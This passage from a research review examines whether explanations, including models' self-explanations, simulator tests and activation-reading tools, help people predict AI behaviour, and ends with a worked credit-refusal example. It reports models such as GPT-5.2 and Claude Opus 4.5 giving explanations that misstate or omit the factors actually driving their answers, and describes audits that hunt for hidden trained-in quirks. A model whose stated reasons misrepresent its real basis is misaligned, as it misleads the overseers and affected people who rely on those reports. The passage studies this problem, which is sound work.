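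One model was linear, meaning it added up a weight for each word. Researchers often assume that such a model needs no further explanation. Participants predicted its output correctly 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% when the training examples showed the words' weights. The other model was BERT, an early language model. Accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and ranged from 55.7% to 60.5% across four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant.

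Participants also had to edit reviews to make the model less confident in its output, and one kind of explanation helped them considerably. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to copy BERT and showed participants the 20 words the linear model associated most strongly with each class, along with highlighted words in the review. On test reviews without highlighting, these participants reversed BERT's output 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had received no explanation. They were no better than that group at predicting BERT's output.

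People may therefore learn some of what influences a model without learning how those influences combine. Someone who knows that "my family" makes a review look fake can delete those words and lower the model's confidence. To predict the output, they would have to weigh those words against all the others. The editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original form of counterfactual simulation. The version later researchers adopted might have missed what these participants had learned.

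### Language models that explain themselves

In Hong and Roth's experiment, 28 student volunteers predicted the behavior of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, first without its self-explanations and then with them. The explanations raised the students' accuracy by only 2 percentage points, to 63.4%, but raised their confidence by more than a point out of 5. All the students had used language models before, most of them frequently.

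In the abstract, the researchers write that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. The human results do not support the word "consistently", because accuracy rose for five of the seven types of altered question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. When a language model had written the altered question freely, volunteers got 160 of 300 right without explanations and 159 with them. The whole gain came from the other four types, such as questions with a word replaced or background facts added. On those, correct answers rose from 270 to 286 out of 400.

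A gain of 2 points on 700 predictions could easily be due to chance. If every prediction were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 7 points. The explanations removed only about 5% of the volunteers' errors. In their results section, Hong and Roth more accurately describe the improvement as modest and uneven, and acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

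Confidence rose much more, by over a quarter of the scale's range. Some of that rise may have come from familiarity, since volunteers received the explanations in the second phase. They ended up much more confident in predictions that were still wrong more than a third of the time.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had left vague, with a phrase such as "if all conditions align". For example, one explanation mentioned a programme providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out what GPT-4 would answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer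 who took this as a clue to its answer about police officers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 Prolific participants wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for a companion chatbot that would offer emotional support. They then rated how strongly they expected it to show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree).

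Participants' ratings differed significantly from the researchers' scores for 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than it scored, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. People who predicted that their prompts would produce more of a trait generally did get more of it, so their errors were mostly about how strong the trait would be.

However, Karny and colleagues calculated the scores from the language model's internal activity after it had processed the prompt, not from the chatbots' behavior. In a check with artificial prompts, these scores tracked the intended level of empathy well, sycophancy moderately and hallucination (making things up) poorly. The rating scale was also coarse, which may have made the participants' predictions look more extreme than they were. The study is better evidence that people overestimate the good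 effects of their instructions than that they misjudge any particular trait.

After making their predictions, about half the participants saw a chart of the chatbot's scores. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. After chatting, they trusted their chatbot somewhat more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but their trust had not grown significantly more. They were also no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour. Nobody predicted the traits again after seeing the chart, so the experiment can't show whether it improved predictions. One participant who had asked for honesty did find the chart useful in practice, noticing that it gave honesty little weight and then seeing the chatbot present false information.

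An agent, which carries out a task in many steps, should be harder to predict than a chatbot answering one question. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of a planning tool, comes closer to this kind of work. Its 131 Prolific participants used explanations to improve a plan and could earn up to £5 extra, depending on how good their plan was. That reward encourages people to work well with the tool, but they can do so by trying one plan after another, without being able to predict what the tool will do next.

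### What helped, and how far the results apply

Explanations helped most when the output depended on one or two things that people could recognize in the next case. Grad-CAM's heatmaps cut people's errors in predicting the husky and wolf classifier by more than half, and that classifier relied on the background. LIME cut errors by nearly 40% for the income model, which used a limited set of personal details. Explanations helped much less when many small influences combined, even if each was simple. The hotel review model had a simple linear form, but its weights were spread over a large vocabulary.

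Explanations sometimes pleased people or made them more confident without clearly improving their predictions. This did not always happen, since the chart of chatbot traits left people's confidence in their predictions unchanged. But it happened often enough that a reader's satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

Many of the experiments that found no effect were too small to detect a small one. An experiment that compared separate groups would need roughly 9,000 independent predictions with explanations and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth had 700 of each. The small studies can rule out a dramatic improvement, but not a smaller one that would be worthwhile for someone who makes thousands of predictions.

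Most participants were also students or online workers who saw the model for the first time that day. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for a task of five to eight minutes, and the apartment experiments paid a flat fee regardless of performance. Poor motivation could explain some weak results, though the workers who judged hotel reviews had bonuses and ample time and still did not improve. These experiments can't show whether a professional overseer, who would have months to learn how a system behaves, would gain more from explanations than a newcomer or would already know most of what they contain.

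Prediction was probably easier in the experiments than at work, because participants knew that their job was to predict the model, while people at work have other things to attend to. But several experiments balanced right and wrong outputs, which probably made the model harder to predict than in everyday use. Except in the tasks on apartment prices and trait ratings, participants chose between two possible outputs. Nobody had to predict a long answer or a series of actions, where one wrong prediction can make all the later ones wrong.

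Larger experiments would resolve some of this, and simple ones don't have to be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one more kind of heatmap at $50 per task, and the hotel study cost about $4,000. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* says controlled studies with people are difficult to scale, and many researchers now have a model read the explanations instead of a person, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

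## Predicting language models with other models as the readers

An LLM simulator is a language model that takes the place of the human reader in a simulatability test. Researchers use simulators mainly because they cost less than human readers. Chen and colleagues needed several predictions for each explanation, and three annotators for each prediction, so they tried GPT-4 as a reader. Simulators also allow far larger experiments. In a study by Mayne and colleagues, one simulator made more than 122,000 predictions without explanations and as many with them, while Hong and Roth's volunteers made 700 of each.

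Early checks were encouraging. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On yes/no questions, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.504 between two people. For the older GPT-3, it was only 0.339. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) had seven language models repeat an earlier user study on counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, though some matched people better than others. Poché and colleagues more cautiously described simulators as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for.

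Changing the reader also changes what a good score means. If people predict a model better after reading an explanation, it has helped them, whereas a simulator's improvement shows that the text contains information some reader can use. That simulator may have access to more knowledge than a person and share the tested model's tendencies. Chen and colleagues regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human, so a test with a simulator is closer to a test of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues use simulators to test faithfulness and do not need them to resemble people. A bank would need its simulator to resemble people if it cited the simulator's score as evidence that its customers could understand a refusal.

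### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets held records of people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The questions asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The seventh posed moral dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes. A model answered the first question in a pair and explained its answer. Five simulators then predicted its answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers tested 18 models, from very small open ones to the leading commercial models of late 2025.

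Averaged over the simulators, explanations improved predictions for every model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain (the share of errors that the explanations removed) ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column below shows how often all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five simulators misled |
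|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but this pattern did not hold among the commercial models. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Explanations removed 42.8% of errors on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse.

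Across the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations misled every simulator. In one such case, GPT-5.2 stated a principle for a moral dilemma, then broke it when given a mirror image of the same dilemma. On the income questions, these failures were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. The researchers therefore think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and saw little sign that the models were hiding social bias. They also warn that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases. An overseer would have no obvious way to tell which explanations were misleading.

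Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a reader that always predicted its most likely answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 77.8%, so randomness explains only a minority of the remaining errors.

Explanations helped weaker simulators more. The three weakest started at 65% to 68% accuracy and improved by 11 or 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% and 79% and improved by about 5 points. The two stronger simulators had fewer errors to correct, but the explanations also removed a smaller share of those errors, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the others.

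Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers tended to expect the same answer again, so this correction might help people less. It probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other baselines.

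To test whether models have special information about themselves, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The researchers attribute this to privileged access, meaning information that a model has about itself and that an outsider could not get from its answers. The Gemma models also had an advantage, although they produce no written reasoning before answering, which suggests that the advantage does not come only from such reasoning.

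The advantage of self-explanations is consistent but small. For the Claude models, self-explanations removed 30.2% of errors and other models' explanations removed 28.0%. In every family, another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Models trained on similar material may weigh a patient's age or an employee's salary in similar ways, so one model's reasons often fit another's behaviour. If so, much of the gain could come from a sensible account of the task and only a little from self-knowledge.

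### Explaining odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had chosen in advance. They built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected replies and tests what caused them. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
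2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting that behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects new replies and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the researchers keep only the well-supported cases.

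In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

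Karvonen and colleagues then turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each item describes a behaviour and a proposed edit, and the reader estimates how likely the edit is to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits that made little difference are still plausible candidates, because the agent had selected them for testing.

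The reader was Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the original conversation. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels.

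None of the tools improved the predictions. The reader was scored on how often it gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not, and guessing would score 50%. On 1,294 items about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The result was much the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the reader. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the reader used the tools.

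The tools changed the reader's predictions, correcting some and making others wrong. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In a case like Gemma's, a reader who learns that the model was representing "max" and "range" still doesn't know whether the name caused the error.

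The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in audits where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed there because the training leaves traces of something that appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, the investigator can check which concepts are active just before it replies and pick one that the conversation never mentioned. This approach would not have identified the cause with randomNum, because that cause was already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

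This is a good reason not to assume that a tool that does well in audits can explain ordinary mistakes. Activations may still help explain them. Karvonen and colleagues allow that better tools might recover the missing connections, or that researchers may also need to examine the model's weights or circuits. They did not let the reader alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result the reader had to predict. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown.

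### Reconciling the two results

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that models write about themselves, while Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from tools that read activations, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Differences between the tests may also explain part of the difference in results.

The employee profiles all covered the same few features. If a model explains that overtime made one employee likely to leave, a reader can use this to predict the model's answer about the next employee, whose profile also mentions overtime. In the CHIVE test, the item itself names the suspected cause, so an explanation that only mentions it adds nothing, and the reader needs to know whether that cause was decisive. CHIVE also selects surprising behaviour, whereas the patients and employees came from ordinary records. Claude Opus 4.8 is also a much stronger reader than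 the five simulators, and the stronger simulators gained less from explanations than the weaker ones.

Other research also suggests the setting matters. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method meant to make models' reasoning more faithful. It gained 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

One of their own experiments comes closer to a test of self-explanation. They trained models to explain the behaviour CHIVE had flagged, and gave the explanations to simulators. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong. A researcher using only weak simulators would have concluded that the training worked.

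They found no sign of privileged access either. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The experiment tested what small models can learn from training, so it doesn't refute the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. A more direct comparison would be to give CHIVE's reader the ordinary self-explanations of leading models, and to try the activation tools on the patient and employee records.

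### Scoring well without the explanation

A simulator may not need an explanation to predict a classifier's output. In the ConSim test, which Poché and colleagues introduced in 2025, a simulator learns about a classifier from examples and explanations, then predicts its output on new texts. One such classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies. In September 2026, Poché and a largely new team re-examined the method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They gave simulators a description of the task and the names of the possible classes, but no examples or explanations. The simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets.

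This is higher than it may sound, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Some of the same texts are probably hard for both models to classify, such as a surgeon's biography that could be mistaken for a physician's.

Adding explanations made little difference. For one group of professions, one method linked dentists with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's main concept for dentists was a set of words, such as "scholarship" and "professor", that counted against the class. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. The researchers suspect that simulators mostly do the classification themselves, but accept that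 this evidence doesn't prove the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most clearly when simulators had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which they did less well on their own.

Poché and colleagues had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that simulators had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Suppose an experimenter tested the invented credit model with "Class 0" for approval and "Class 1" for refusal. An explanation stating that Class 1 means refusal would contain nothing about income or debt, but a simulator could combine it with general knowledge of lending to predict the model's decisions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested a dummy explanation of this kind, which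 only named the predicted class, and it scored higher than every genuine method. Removing the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms could reveal them too.

The researchers recommend including such a dummy in every comparison where the labels are hidden, using several simulators, and choosing tasks that simulators can't easily solve by themselves. They tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so larger simulators may make better use of explanations. These problems affect the study by Mayne and colleagues less, because they did not hide the labels and a simulator that could do the task by itself would have had a higher baseline.

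### Marked evidence against written reasoning

Simulators also make it easy to compare different kinds of explanation on the same questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer, with rationales that the model writes itself. Three small open models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage, including whether it would decline to answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

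| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten more fluently by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

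A single word gave the simulator too little context, and fluent writing did not make the evidence more useful. The step-by-step reasoning helped most, probably because it often showed how a model handled missing information. In one example, GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no eastern one, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

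Much of this information was about the passage rather than the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and 18.2 on average when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models. Most of the benefit carried over from one model to another, as it did with the patients and employees.

The ranking may not apply to other tasks. In Hong and Roth's earlier study of general-knowledge questions, justifications written after the answer helped simulators about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. A company could easily choose a different explanation format depending on which study it relied on.

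### What a simulator's score says about people

In Hong and Roth's earlier study, simulators and volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the same questions, so their predictions can be compared directly. The researchers report that their simulator made the same yes/no prediction as the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. These averages match their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of two simulators. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1, the stronger one, agreed with the volunteers only about 57% of the time.

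If yes and no were equally common, chance would produce 50% agreement, and 60% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.2, far below the 0.486 that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4. But the tasks were different. Chen and colleagues asked whether the explanation implied an answer to the next question, while Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess every time, using whatever clues they could find. People and models may agree fairly well about what a text implies but guess differently when it doesn't imply an answer. Their agreement also varied widely by type of question. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the volunteers on 82% of the questions with added background facts but only 30% of those that reversed an assumption.

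Explanations also appeared to help the simulators much more than the volunteers. They raised average accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one, but by only 2 for the volunteers. Most of this difference arose because simulators could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, whereas volunteers always had to choose. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's explanations, the share of questions it attempted rose from about 65% to 82%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose by only 2 or 3 points, close to the volunteers' gain. This comparison is rough because the set of attempted questions differed with and without explanations, but it shows how easily a scoring rule can make explanations look much more helpful to models than to people.

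A simulator could disagree with people on individual questions and still identify the better of two explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two inaccurate thermometers that both show which of two rooms is warmer. The simulator ranks the explanations correctly if its errors for the two differ by less than the real difference between the explanations for people. They repeated five human studies with 14 models. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models tended towards the professionals' ranking, but only five did so clearly.

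Kenny and colleagues note that rankings are fragile when people's results are close together, as they often are. In another of the five studies, people who learned to predict blood alcohol levels were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in a control group. A small difference in a simulator's errors could reverse that order. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) had AI agents repeat 12 well-known experiments on people and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the original participants. Neither larger models nor simple combinations of models reliably came closer.

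A simulator's score therefore doesn't measure how accurately a person would predict a system, and it is only weak evidence about which of two similar explanations would help a person more. It is more useful for screening explanations. A researcher could reasonably drop an explanation that helps no simulator, such as a single influential word, and spend the budget for human participants on the rest.

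## Explanations that pass one test and fail the other

The lender told applicant A that an income of 30,000 would have changed the result. The invented credit model is small enough that anyone can apply both tests to this explanation and check the answers by hand.

### The verdicts on A's explanation

A court would probably accept the sentence, because it is clear, gives a real cause of the refusal and lets A challenge the decision. Paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment also allows a national court to accept this kind of statement. But the sentence would serve A badly if the lender had made a mistake about something else. Suppose A had spent six years in the job but the lender had recorded two. A would have qualified for the loan with the correct record, but the sentence gives A no reason to check it.

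An experimenter would ask a reader of the sentence about other applicants, such as B and C. Neither has missed a payment.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Reader's prediction | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,000 | 45% of income | Two | Approve | Refuse |
| C | 28,000 | 35% of income | Six | Refuse | Approve |

A reader who treats the sentence as the lender's rule gets both wrong. B owes too much for the income route, and C qualifies by the job route, which the lender never mentioned. Selbst and Barocas (2018) warned in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people naturally extend the reasons for one decision to similar cases, though a complex model may decide those cases on a different basis.

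B and C are unusually bad cases for the sentence, so a fairer count includes every kind of applicant. An applicant meets or fails each of the four conditions, which makes sixteen kinds. The model approves seven and refuses nine. The table shows how many of the sixteen a reader would predict correctly if they took each statement as the whole rule.

| What the reader believes leads to approval | Correct, of 16 | B | C |
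|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reader knows only that the model refused A) | 9 | Right | Wrong |
| An income of 30,000 | 11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| An income of 30,000, or five years in the job | 11 | Wrong | Right |
| An income of 30,000 with debt under 40% | 13 | Right | Wrong |
| An income of 30,000 with debt under 40%, or five years in the job | 13 | Right | Right |
| All four conditions | 16 | Right | Right |

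The lender's sentence therefore helps a little overall, although real applicants would not be spread evenly over the sixteen kinds. Adding the debt limit and the five years in the job corrects the predictions for B and C. A reader would still mispredict the decision for someone with six years in the job and a missed payment, so the explanation also needs the fourth condition to make every prediction correct.

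If the explanation also includes A's other cause of refusal but leaves out its condition, the reader's predictions are no better overall. The reader now predicts C's result correctly but wrongly expects the model to approve people with long service who have missed payments. A lawyer would still prefer this version, because it gives A a second ground for challenging the refusal.

### When the full rule is too long

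This lender could easily have given the whole rule: "We lend to people who earn at least 30,000 and owe less than 40% of their income, or who have spent five years in their job and missed no payments." Most applicants could follow that, but real scoring systems can be much harder to describe.

Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who studied American credit scoring around 1980. One system gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 points for roughly the next two years. They could not reach 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A notice that mentioned only "length of residence" would suggest that staying put helps, but an applicant who had been there for a year would lose three points by waiting another year. An accurate notice would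 need the whole scale, and perhaps a similar one for every other factor. Selbst and Barocas describe this as a dilemma, because a simple account of such a system leaves information out and a complete one would probably overwhelm the applicant.

Taylor also imagined a system that adds up points for eight factors. An applicant who falls one point short could have got the loan by doing better on any of them, so all eight are equally good reasons for the refusal. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original American rules on refusal notices, thought that more than four reasons were unlikely to help. The lender would then have to choose four of the eight arbitrarily. The credit model would exceed the same limit if it had five routes instead of two, since every refused applicant would have failed all five and could have got the loan by any of them.

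Selbst and Barocas noted in 2018 that American lenders seemed to avoid complicated models, probably because the law required them to explain why they refused credit. A duty to give reasons can therefore make a system easier to predict, even if no court tests whether people can predict it.

If the model stays complicated, short explanations of it have to leave things out. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. They gave DiCE, the counterfactual tool that the data protection experts had assessed, 5 for mentioning only features that affect the output, 4 for brevity, 3 for completeness and 1 for stability (giving similar explanations in similar cases). These ratings are the researchers' own judgments based on the literature, but they fit A's sentence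 well, since it is true and short and also incomplete.

### What one decision can reveal about a model

A general result underlies the trouble with B and C. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an explanation of a single decision can teach someone about the whole model. They start with the set of models the reader considers possible. The decision rules out every model that would have produced a different decision, and the explanation rules out every remaining model for which it would be false.

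Ruling out a few models is not enough to make an explanation informative in their sense. The models that remain must also be less flexible as a group. To measure flexibility, they use a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity. Imagine picking n inputs at random and tossing a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set F that matches those labels best:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

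Here xᵢ is an input, σᵢ is its coin toss, and f(xᵢ) is a model's score for that input. "Sup" means the best match any model in F can achieve, and E means the average over many random inputs and tosses. If F contains a matching model for almost any set of labels, the reader has learned little about what the real model will do elsewhere. An explanation is informative if it lowers Rₙ.

For counterfactual explanations, the answer depends on what the reader already knows:

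- **The model could be almost anything.** If it could be a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function, a bare counterfactual is uninformative. Whatever labels the coins produce, some tree matches them, and a slightly larger tree matches them and the counterfactual as well.
- **The reader knows that the model is simple.** A tree that asks at most K questions in a row has at most 2ᴷ endings. The original case takes up one ending and the counterfactual another, which leaves one fewer for everything else. The explanation is informative.
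- **The explanation covers a whole region.** If the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the result, the reader learns the output for every case within that distance. This is informative even when the model could be very complex, but the software in use does not normally provide such a guarantee.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP, which divides a score among the factors, is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

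The credit model fits into a decision tree with at most four questions in a row. The lender's sentence would be informative to a reader who knew this, but that reader could still be wrong about B and C. The theorem sets a low bar because informativeness, according to Günther and colleagues, is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They have not yet measured how much information an explanation carries.

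They suggest two remedies, and both would work for A. The lender could disclose something about the model, for example that a higher income, a lower share of debt or more years in the job never counts against anyone. The reader would then know that the model approves anyone at least as well placed on every point as A would be with an income of 30,000, and refuses anyone no better placed than A on any point. The reader would also know that A's case does not determine the outcome for B, who has heavier debts than A, or for C, who has been in the job longer. Alternatively, the lender could give a rule without exceptions: "We refuse everyone who earns under 30,000 and has been in their job for less than five years." This rule is hardly longer than the original sentence and includes both causes of A's refusal.

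The proofs assume that the inputs are lists of numbers spread smoothly over a range, and that software computes each explanation perfectly. They leave out the human reader. An obvious objection is that an explanation of one decision need only explain that decision. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods work by probing the model on other inputs, and that it is hard to judge an explanation's quality in isolation. This is a good reply when deciding whether to trust explanation software. It is weaker in A's case, because A can challenge the decision with one true fact about A's own application. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act. That seems right for an auditor who has to look for discrimination across the whole model, but a single applicant needs less to mount a challenge.

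### A principle that the model did not follow

Mayne and colleagues gave language models a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four people inside, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it kills two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal.

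GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people outside the car. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the moral difference between action and inaction, and described the two groups as socially and professionally equivalent. When the researchers swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and having the men cross, both models chose to swerve.

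A court could detect this only by comparing the first answer with another one, because the first answer's reasoning is clear, addresses the main issue, and rests on a principle many people accept. Courts have found stated reasons to be contrived before, but in the census case the evidence came from internal documents, and a model may leave no comparable evidence.

Someone challenging a human official's decision would have to find a real case that matched their own except for gender. Someone challenging a model's decision can submit the same facts again with the genders swapped, as an experimenter would, which would give the court the evidence it lacked.

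One pair of answers from each model is weak evidence, however, because language models sometimes give different answers to the same question. All four answers spared the women, which is consistent with a preference for saving women, but each model answered each version only once. Mayne and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate explanations that misled every simulator. A careful expert witness would put both versions to the model many times and reverse the order of the options.

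Another example shows how an explanation can mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 1994 census data on a white, never-married woman who worked full time as an executive manager, and had to predict whether she earned more than $50,000. It predicted that she did, citing mainly her occupation. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but did not mention race or marital status. When the researchers changed the description to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000.

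The explanation may have been right that occupation mattered. The researchers changed race and marital status together, so the two answers cannot show which of them mattered, or whether the difference was due to chance. A court would want each tested separately. US credit law forbids discrimination on either ground, so a lender that relied on such predictions could be liable in either case, but the applicant would need to know which to allege.

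### Good predictions without a reason

Suppose the largest employer in one district closed last year. Most people there have since found new jobs that pay less than 30,000, so they qualify by neither route, and the credit model refuses 97 of every 100 applicants from the district. The statement "it refuses nearly everyone from this district" predicts these decisions very well, as the branch did in the earlier example, but the model does not use addresses. If the lender gave A the district as the reason for refusal, A could prove that the address was wrong and still not get the loan.

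Even if the model did use addresses, the statement would describe how the lender treats people from the district without justifying that treatment.

The statement could still be useful evidence. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both correlated with race. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, because the model doesn't use it. But if the explanation predicted the scores accurately, Zerilli would still value it for picking up that correlation. Selbst and Barocas point out that someone who receives a refusal notice cannot tell from it how often the lender refuses similar people. If most people in the district belonged to one ethnic group, the 97% figure could help an applicant argue that a neutral-looking rule harms that group disproportionately.

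The district example also shows that a rule can be uninformative in the informativeness theorem's sense and still be useful for prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule with exceptions is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because such a tree can have exceptions anywhere. Their theorem measures informativeness by how flexible the remaining possible models are. Someone who applies the 97% rule to random applicants from the district will still be right about 97% of the time, however complex the model is.

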